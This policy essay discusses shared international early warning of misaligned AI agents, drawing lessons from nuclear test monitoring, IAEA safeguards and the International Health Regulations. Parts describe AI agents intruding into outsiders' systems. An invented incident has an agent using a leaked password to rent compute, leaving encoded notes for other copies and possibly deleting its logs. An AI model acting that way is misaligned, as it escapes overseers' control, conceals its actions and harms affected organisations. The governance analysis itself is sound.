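# Shared early warning of misaligned AI with national response

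## Sharing detection while each state keeps its own response

Some international arrangements combine *shared detection* of a threat with a *distributed response*. Several states pool their observations, or the analysis of them, so that all see the same evidence, and each state then decides under its own law what to do about the warning. For example, stations in dozens of countries monitor for nuclear explosions and send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which has no power to punish a state that tests a bomb. Similarly, governments report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), which can declare an emergency, and each government then decides whether to screen travellers or close a border.

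AI agents may give this arrangement a new use. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as writing and running code, opening accounts and sending messages. In 2026, agents being tested at several companies got into systems that belonged to outsiders. If agents coordinated such intrusions in several countries at the same time, each government would see only part of the activity, perhaps a payment fraud in one country and an unexplained bill for computing time in another. According to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts under the UN General Assembly, found in its first brief that a local failure could spread across borders and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

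One remedy would be a world body that both detects misaligned AI and responds to it on behalf of all states. To be useful, it would need the power to shut down data centres and cut network connections in any country, even against the wishes of that country's government. This would make it a *central authority*, a body that can bind states or compel action rather than only inform or advise. A dominant state, or a faction among the body's own officials, could use this power against a commercial rival or a disfavoured country. They could easily find a pretext, since few outsiders could check a claim about a runaway AI system.

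The great powers are unlikely to grant it anyway. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that the United States has no incentive to let international agreements constrain an industry it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that opens confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to third parties. They also find that allies and rivals disagree over basic facts. Shared early warning is meant to address this disagreement. It would give governments a *common picture*, an account of what is happening that all members hold at the same time and know the others hold, while leaving each government's power to act unchanged.

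*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) proposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much. That is reassuring only if the humans can act as a group, which is hard for nearly two hundred governments when each is ignorant of what the others know. Copies of one AI system might share a goal and exchange messages in seconds while two ministries are still working out whether they are looking at the same event, and the humans could lose ground despite holding far more resources. This is a worry rather than a forecast, since Christiano meant the proposition as an assumption for the sake of argument, and agents from rival developers may have no common goal.

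### Misaligned activity and loss of control

*Misaligned AI activity* means actions an AI system takes on its own that its developers and users did not intend or authorise. The word "misaligned" more often describes a system than its actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, applies it to a system with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. A warning system has to work with actions, because a foreign government can see a login, a payment or a file in the wrong place but cannot inspect a propensity.

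The nearest official term is "control incident", from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance by the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. The term covers significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the controls that keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident. Unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery all count. A separate category, the near-miss, covers events that stopped short of becoming incidents but carried a foreseeable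 or imminent risk of doing so.

The definition excludes agents that an attacker has hijacked by hiding instructions in text they read. To an affected bank or power company, a hijacked agent and a misaligned one can look identical, so a shared detector would have to collect reports of both and sort them afterwards.

*Loss of control* is more serious, and means that people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system. An agent that breaks a rule but halts when its operator switches it off has misbehaved, but nobody has lost control of it. Official definitions differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) requires only that human oversight fail to adequately constrain an autonomous AI,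 with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a far lower bar and includes a system that deviates from its designers' rules or operates beyond its intended scope. On a literal reading, an agent that alters one forbidden file could qualify under the bill, though it would fall far short of the *International AI Safety Report* threshold. Two governments could therefore read the same log and issue opposite statements about whether control was lost, each correct by its own definition.

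Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared many such definitions and warn that the confusion invites people to cry wolf. They grade cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and arrive at three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
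- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

A shared warning is most useful while a deviation is turning into a bounded loss of control. Before that, an engineer can usually deal with the problem, and after a strict loss of control there is nobody to warn.

Experts disagree about how near loss of control is. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* named three conditions for it (sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an environment that gives the system an opportunity) and judged that the capabilities were still lacking. By September, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, was saying that all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents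 advance* (2026). Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, regards the recent incidents primarily as engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Even if LeCun is right, there is a case for shared warning, because an engineering failure in one country can still do damage in another, but his view would change how much cost and intrusion the warning system would justify.

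### Four premises

The argument for pooling detection and leaving response alone rests on four claims.

1. Detection gains from pooling. States together can see what none of them sees alone.
2. Response carries most of the coercive power. An international body could do most of its harm by acting, and much less by watching.
3. States can separate the two. They can share evidence without handing over the decision.
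4. Separate responses can be quick enough, and sufficient.

If all four premises hold, sharing detection while each state keeps its own response gives much of the protection of a world body with far less danger. None of the premises is safe to assume, and the sections below test each one.

Pooling signals helps only when the observers see different things. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* calls for an early-warning mechanism that assembles weak signals. Oddities that mean nothing on their own may mean a great deal together. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. If ten governments all depend on one developer's logs, they will be pooling ten reports of the same observation.

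Detection seems to require less coercion than response, because a government can read a report without the court orders and police it would need to close a data centre. But a warning can do damage by itself, since a public alarm about one company's model could wipe out much of that company's value before any government had issued an order.

There is some support for sharing evidence while leaving decisions to each state in what governments already want. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes President Xi Jinping's call, at a Politburo session that April, for China to build systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Those are national systems, and a state that has built its own response will not readily give it up. The difficulty is that somebody has to interpret the evidence before states decide how to respond, and once an official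 body has called an event a loss of control, a government is not entirely free to do nothing.

The fourth premise has the least literature behind it. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that there is extensive work on preventing AI systems from going wrong and very little on what to do once one is operating outside human control. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, even within one country. When many countries are involved, one government's failure to act may also be enough to leave the agents a refuge.

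### The warning chain

Stopping an event takes seven steps, which together form the *warning chain*: observe, transmit, combine, judge, announce, decide and act. An invented incident shows what happens at each step.

A software company in country A sets an agent to speed up a slow simulation. Without being told to, the agent uses a leaked password to rent computing time in country B and leaves encoded notes in a public code library that a firm in country C hosts. Other copies of the same model, working for other customers, read the notes and start renting machines too, also without instruction.

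*Observe.* A cloud provider in B notices that accounts with stolen credentials are running a program it does not recognise. The volunteers who maintain the code library in C find strange text in it. The company in A discovers that an hour of its agent's logs is missing. These could be ordinary fraud, spam and a bug.

*Transmit.* Each organisation tells its own government, which passes the report to a *fusion centre*, where analysts combine observations from many sources. Delays at this step have been long. A security vendor's co-founder, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, puts the gap between one 2026 breach and OpenAI's notice to Australia at 84 days. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes that every report state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects,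 so that organisations in different countries can compare cases.

When analysts at the centre combine the evidence from A, B and C, they find the encoded text from C inside the program running in B. The earliest note dates from the missing hour in A, so the analysts now treat the three oddities as one event.

*Judge.* Someone must now decide what the event was. The agents may have acted without instructions, or a criminal gang may have planted the notes to hijack them. An official answer is a *verdict*, a finding about what an event was or who is responsible, and it can be wrong even when the data about the event are good.

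*Announce.* The centre tells its members, and perhaps the public, how serious the matter is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warnings by level. Level 3 covers several incidents in live use with a consistent pattern, while the criteria for Level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Analysts could argue for either level in this case, since the missing logs may be due to concealment or a fault. If the gang turns out to be behind all the incidents, an announcement of misaligned activity will have been a *false alarm*, a warning of an event that had not occurred.

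Each government then decides how to respond. Country A orders the developer to suspend the model. Country B's law lets a ministry freeze the accounts the same afternoon, while Country C needs a judge's approval first. Country D, where a few copies of the model have also rented machines, has an election that week and waits for more evidence.

*Act.* Technicians revoke passwords, switch off machines and delete the notes. In D the copies go on running.

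The delays in the first five steps add up to one total that applies to every state. The states then decide and act in parallel, so the overall response finishes only when the slowest state that hosts an agent has finished. A faster fusion centre would not have affected D. The US guidance instead covers how a single organisation prepares, detects, responds, recovers and reports, and notifying government is the ninth of its ten practices.

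### Four ways to divide the chain

Existing arrangements stop pooling at different points.

| Arrangement | What members share | Last step they pool | What each state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test monitoring | Measurements and their technical analysis | Combine | The verdict on whether an event was a nuclear test, and any reaction to it |
| International Health Regulations | A common alarm | Announce | Its own health measures, within treaty limits |
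| Nuclear safeguards | A finding that a state has breached its obligations | Judge; the finding then goes to all members and the UN Security Council | Its own reaction, apart from anything the Security Council orders |
| Intelligence alliances | Selected reports to chosen partners, with no common organ | Transmit | Its own analysis, verdict, decision and action |

WHO's health alarm is an official judgement about an event, while the safeguards finding of the nuclear inspectorate's board is an official judgement about a state. This distinction may be hard to maintain for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else in AI development, so an alarm about a frontier model would in most cases point to a company in one of those two countries, and that company's government might well take it as an accusation.

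### Hotlines, commands and regulators

Shared early warning pools governments' observations, whereas a crisis hotline only lets two governments talk once one of them has something to say. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recounts that, before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, US officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar back-channels, modelled on the Cold War "red phones". But if each government holds half the evidence and neither knows it, neither will know to use the hotline.

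At the opposite extreme, a joint military command pools both detection and response. At the North American Aerospace Defense Command, one commander oversees both the surveillance of the skies over the United States and Canada and the fighters that respond. The two countries can accept this because they are close allies defending the same continent.

A common regulator sets rules before anything goes wrong and checks that companies follow them. In October 2026 about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents. The standards are a form of regulation, while the registry is closer to shared detection, though slow, because others would learn from incidents only after the fact, much as airlines learn from crash investigations. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية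 لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reported that Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, said international cooperation on reporting need not mean one regulatory system for every state.

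## Nuclear monitoring with and without a verdict

Two organisations in Vienna monitor nuclear weapons activity. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) watches for nuclear explosions worldwide and leaves each member state to decide what an event was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes, and its 35-nation Board of Governors can find that a state has broken its obligations. Only the IAEA issues verdicts, so the two records help show whether a shared detector for AI should do so. The comparison is rough, because an explosion sends waves across borders while a few hundred kilograms of uranium can go undetected in a tunnel.

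### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. To monitor compliance, the CTBTO is building a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. It had certified 307 of these 337 facilities by February 2026. The stations use four technologies, and the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the progress on each.

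| Technology | What the stations record | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 80 | 73 |

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound readings can show where and when an event happened, and often whether people caused it. But to confirm that an explosion was nuclear, analysts need radioactive particles or gases, which the wind may take days or weeks to carry to a station.

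Stations sign their readings digitally, so that tampering shows, and send them to the International Data Centre in Vienna within seconds. Computers there search each station's record for signals and then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. The matching is the hard part, because waves from an earthquake in Chile and a mine blast in Siberia can reach the same station minutes apart. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, members then receive results in stages, counted from the time of the event:

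- After one hour, they get an automatic list of events based on the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations.
- After four hours, a second automatic list adds infrasound and readings from auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only on request.
- After six hours, a third automatic list adds whatever has come in late.
- Within two days, they get the Reviewed Event Bulletin, in which analysts have checked and corrected the computers' work.

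Radionuclide results take longer. Experts issue a reviewed report about three days after a station collects an air sample, and they model the winds backwards to find where the material may have come from.

Members therefore get a rough answer quickly and a better one later, and they know which one they have. A government can react within the hour, at the risk that analysts will have revised the rough answer by the second day. A fusion centre for AI incidents could release its findings in the same way.

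Members are entitled to all the raw data as well as the centre's analysis. Many have set up a national data centre, usually at an earthquake institute or a radiation-monitoring agency, where their own scientists can check the analysis or redo it. For members that lack the staff, the CTBTO provides training and a software package, "NDC in a box". The national centres matter because the treaty leaves the final judgement on any event to states. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) contrasts this with other weapons treaties, whose members can ask a technical secretariat to help judge whether someone has broken the rules.

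### Six North Korean tests

The only nuclear tests that any state has announced this century are North Korea's six. The network detected all of them.

| Date | Time of explosion (UTC) | Approximate magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 01:35 | 4.1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 00:54 | 4.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 02:57 | 4.9 |
| 6 January 2016 | 01:30 | 4.8 |
| 9 September 2016 | 00:30 | 5.1 |
| 3 September 2017 | 03:30 | 6.1 |

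Each unit on the logarithmic magnitude scale means ten times the ground motion, so the 2017 test shook the ground about a hundred times as hard as the 2006 test. According to the CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime*, members had the location, time, depth and magnitude of the tests within two hours.

It was harder to prove that the explosions were nuclear. A station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan did so 55 days after the February 2013 test. The network found none after the 2009 test. This caused no difficulty, because North Korea announced every test. If it had denied the 2009 explosion, other governments would have had a seismic record from a known test site but no radioactive trace. Few would have believed the denial, since a conventional blast of that size would have needed thousands of tonnes of explosive, but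 governments would have had to infer that the explosion was nuclear.

The tests also show that accurate shared information achieves little by itself. The Security Council responded to each test with sanctions, but North Korea kept testing.

### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its force reaches the surrounding rock. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the treaty. China called the accusation groundless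 and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would do so.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded the same day. He said its network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave a time of 09:18 GMT and a magnitude of 2.75. In a second statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far too small for it to assess their cause with confidence.

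Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd first reported nothing suggestive of an explosion and then, eleven days later, reported two events of unknown cause. The two statements are compatible if the first covers only events that looked like a nuclear test and the second covers any event in that minute. But a government that had seen only the first statement could fairly have concluded that nothing had happened. The wording of press statements matters a great deal when an organisation has no power to issue a verdict, because people will treat the statements as one.

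The *detection threshold* of a system is the smallest event it can reliably tell from background noise. The CTBTO puts its own at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, though the threshold varies by location. Chalmers and Wingo cite a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state would have to keep an underground test below 100 tons to be 90 per cent confident of evading the seismic network. Near old test sites, seismologists can compare a new signal with records of past explosions, and Liang cites two experts who think the network may detect underground explosions of a few tons there.

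Detecting an event is also easier than identifying it. This event had a magnitude of 2.75 and moved the ground about 22 times less than North Korea's smallest test. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also detected the signal and examined its mix of waves. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides and makes mainly compressional waves, while an earthquake slides blocks of rock past each other and makes stronger shear waves. The signal had strong compressional waves, as an explosion would. But NORSAR cautioned that natural earthquakes can look similar when the evidence comes from a single good station, and it could neither confirm nor refute the US claim.

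Relying on a single station also made the location uncertain. Analysts can locate an event from the differences in arrival times at several stations, but with only one they have to estimate the direction and distance of the source from the waves themselves, and a small error can move the result by tens of kilometres. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site.

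The claim of decoupling further widened the range of possible explanations. NORSAR estimated the events at 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. Liang reports that decoupling in hard rock, like that at Lop Nur, could cut the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If China used a cavity and it worked that well, the true yield could have been anywhere from 60 tonnes (3 × 20) to 600 tonnes (15 × 40). The signal would also fit a small earthquake. Radioactive gas might have shown whether it was a nuclear test, but nobody has announced finding any.

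Yeaw gave more detail on 23 February. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, reports that he based the US conclusion on a recording from the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan and called the event a "probable explosion", inconsistent with an earthquake or mining. Makanchi belongs to the CTBTO's network, so the United States was not relying only on a secret sensor. NORSAR and the United States drew different conclusions from much the same evidence, so sharing it was not enough to produce agreement.

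A formal request for an explanation, or an on-site inspection, might have narrowed the question. The treaty provides for both, but only after it enters into force. That requires ratification by all 44 states listed in its annex, and nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Both the accuser and the accused are among the nine states whose missing ratifications prevent inspections. The monitoring network already operates because the 187 signatories set up a preparatory commission to build and run it in the meantime.

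If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have put its question directly to China, which would have had 48 hours to answer, or gone through the treaty's Executive Council, with a limit of 96 hours. An inspection would have needed the votes of 30 of the council's 51 members. Chalmers and Wingo judge it highly likely that inspectors would find evidence of an explosion larger than about 100 tons. Speed matters, though, because xenon-133, one of the gases they would look for, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have found some, but none would have been left by 2026.

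Even then, the United States would have had to persuade 30 governments, perhaps with evidence it was unwilling to show them. Yeaw acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust US assessments. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected that the non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, would certainly not criticise China based on US claims. The shared data narrowed the dispute by ruling out a large, openly conducted test, but governments could still believe whichever country they already trusted about whether there had been a small one.

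### How nuclear safeguards work

Uranium in a sealed container gives off nothing that a neighbouring country can record, so the IAEA cannot rely on distant stations, and its inspectors need the state to let them in. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's network leaves traces abroad, as a nuclear explosion does. But the developer's own logs and unreleased models are more like the sealed uranium, because outsiders need to be given access to examine them.

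Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons agree to *safeguards*, which are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A state declares all its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors visit the facilities, count and weigh the material, take samples, and compare the results with the state's accounts. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. Inspectors call the unbroken record these provide "continuity of knowledge". If they lose it, they may have to measure everything again.

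The agency uses two measures to set its goals. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in production. A *timeliness goal* is the time within which inspectors should be able to detect that such an amount has gone missing. It is shorter for material that needs less work to turn into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
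|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These figures are conventions. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less. Still, they let the agency describe a stockpile in terms any government can understand. For example, the IAEA estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Press reports accordingly describe it as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

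Ordinary safeguards work well on declared material but much less well on material a state has hidden. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997, is meant to fill this gap. A state that adopts it must declare far more, including uranium mines and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take swabs there.

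The agency also uses intelligence from member states. It has no spy satellites or informants of its own, so a tip may be the only reason to look at a particular building. But a state may supply false information. In 2003 the IAEA received documents from the United States that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and its experts soon established that they were forged. When a tip is genuine, inspectors can gather their own evidence. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium, evidence that other states could take seriously without trusting Israel.

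Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance by a state to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board can call on the state to remedy the breach, and it reports the breach to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The technical staff establish the facts, and the Board, which consists of governments, votes on whether those facts constitute non-compliance.

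Board members do not see all the information behind a report. Chalmers and Wingo point out that safeguards agreements forbid the IAEA from passing on what it learns through them to any state, organisation or person, whereas the CTBTO gives its raw data to every member. States accept inspectors partly because the inspectors keep what they learn confidential, but this means other governments cannot redo the analysis and must decide whether to trust the agency. AI developers would probably insist on similar secrecy before letting anyone examine their systems, and a shared detector operated on those terms could not also give every member the raw evidence.

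### Iraq before 1991 and North Korea in 1993

Iraq was under safeguards throughout the 1980s. Inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, its main nuclear site, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at secret plants elsewhere. The inspectors had no practical way to look there, and Western intelligence agencies missed much of the programme too. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. When the Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991, the finding added little to what was already known.

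One part of the Iraqi programme shows why the timeliness goals exist. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and build a single weapon. Inspections were six months apart, so Iraq could have made substantial progress before anyone noticed.

A decade earlier, in June 1981, Israel had bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that was also under safeguards. The attack destroyed a possible source of plutonium. Some historians argue that it pushed Iraq into a larger and better hidden programme, though others think Iraq would have sought the bomb regardless. If the attack did push Iraq that way, one state's response made the shared safeguards less useful to all the others.

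The agency did better in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors analysed samples from the plant and found a mix of radioactive elements that did not fit a single separation. They concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it admitted. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea appeared to have hidden nuclear waste, and Board members saw the photographs at a closed meeting in February 1993.

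North Korea refused to open the two sites. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a separate deal, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production and inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal left the question of past production for later. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and four years later it tested its first bomb.

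The two cases show different kinds of failure. In Iraq, the inspectors never had the evidence. In North Korea, they found it within a year and the Board acted on it within weeks, but the governments that had to respond could not agree on strong enough measures.

### Iran since June 2025

The Board's most recent finding of this kind came on 12 June 2025, when it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in non-compliance. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), bases the finding on Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and it left the timing of a report to the Security Council for later.

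DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow, one of its existing plants. On the same day, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the visit never happened. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

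In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution urging Iran to cooperate fully, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) describes the cancellation as a response. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors stopped work a second time.

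By then much of what the agency knew came from commercial satellite images. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by its Director General, Rafael Grossi, describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Inspectors asked to see the tunnels, and Iran refused. The report lists 22 declared nuclear facilities, 13 of which were undamaged by the June 2025 attacks. In the months before the report, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station. Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards impracticable, but bomb damage alone cannot explain why inspectors could not visit most of the undamaged sites.

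The Board returned to the matter twice more in 2026. In June it passed a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), which noted that checks on Iran's enriched uranium were long overdue by the agency's normal standards. On 9 September, nearly fifteen months after the original finding, it voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi asked for immediate access at a Council meeting in October.

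The situation had not improved by November. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. It had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that four Western governments complained at a Board meeting on 19 November that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The timeliness goal for such material is one month.

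The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also left every government, including those that attacked, less certain where the most dangerous uranium was. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg of it, which would be nearly five significant quantities, remains at one site, but inspectors have not been able to confirm this. When each state chooses its own response, any state with the means can respond in a way that stops shared monitoring from working.

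### What a verdict adds and what it costs

A verdict can give governments a shared basis for acting. After the Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The Board followed the same procedure in 2026, but the great powers no longer all want to act on the result. An analyst at the International Crisis Group called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose the Board's decision and can veto any measure.

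A finding by an international body also spares smaller states from having to reach their own conclusion. Few of the governments that voted on Iran could have investigated uranium particles in a warehouse themselves. No comparable body could rule on the events of 22 June 2020, so a country without its own seismologists had to rely mostly on what the American or Chinese government said.

Findings against a state do reduce inspectors' access, but it is hard to measure by how much. The Board's finding of June 2025 came one day before the bombing, so nobody can tell how Iran would have responded to the finding alone. Iran's cancellation of the Cairo agreement is better evidence, because it came within hours of a Board resolution, with no new attack in between. Even so, Iran lost little by cancelling, since it had not yet let inspectors into the bombed sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal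 from the NPT when inspectors were still only asking to see two buildings, before the Board had found it in non-compliance. A state with something to hide may therefore object to the inspection as much as to the verdict. Similarly, a detector of misaligned AI that depends on voluntary access to developers' records is most at risk of losing that access when a finding against a developer or its government looks likely.

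The attack came one day after the finding, which also damaged the agency's reputation for neutrality. Israel must have prepared its campaign long before the Board voted, and the sequence does not show that the vote caused it. But people can easily mistake a careful legal finding about poor cooperation for a declaration that a country is building a bomb, and a government planning an attack has a strong reason to encourage that mistake.

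Iran's main complaint was that the IAEA had not condemned the Israeli and US attacks. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation for this reason. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and had recalled resolutions that treat such attacks as a violation of international law, but Iran wanted an explicit condemnation. Once an organisation judges states, its silence about one of them can look like taking sides.

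The CTBTO has avoided most of this. China and the United States both host its stations, and in 2025 it certified a new infrasound station in China and sent maintenance teams to two others there. It has also had less to offer, since it could not answer the one question about June 2020 that governments cared about. Countries have not always kept sending it data, even though it issues no verdicts. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion released radiation at a Russian naval test range, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending readings to Vienna. A Russian deputy foreign minister said sending them was voluntary, and Russia can keep taking that position as long as the treaty is not in force.

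## Reporting duties and a common alarm under the International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization has nothing for disease comparable to the CTBTO's stations or the IAEA's inspectors. It learns of an outbreak when a government reports one, or when a doctor, a journalist or a neighbouring country mentions it before the government does. The International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty that binds nearly every state, set out what governments must report, how quickly, and who can raise an international alarm.

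States agreed on the basic text in 2005, two years after SARS, a new lung disease, spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries. China had told WHO little about the disease for the first three months. The old Regulations did not require China to report it, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The 2005 version covers any event that might spread across borders, including one whose cause is unknown. A reporting rule for AI incidents would need similar breadth, since the most worrying incidents may not resemble earlier ones.

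### From a hospital ward to a global alarm

Each state has a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Clinics and local health departments send reports of unusual illness up to the national level, where officials have 48 hours to assess anything urgent. They use a decision chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which asks four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
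2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

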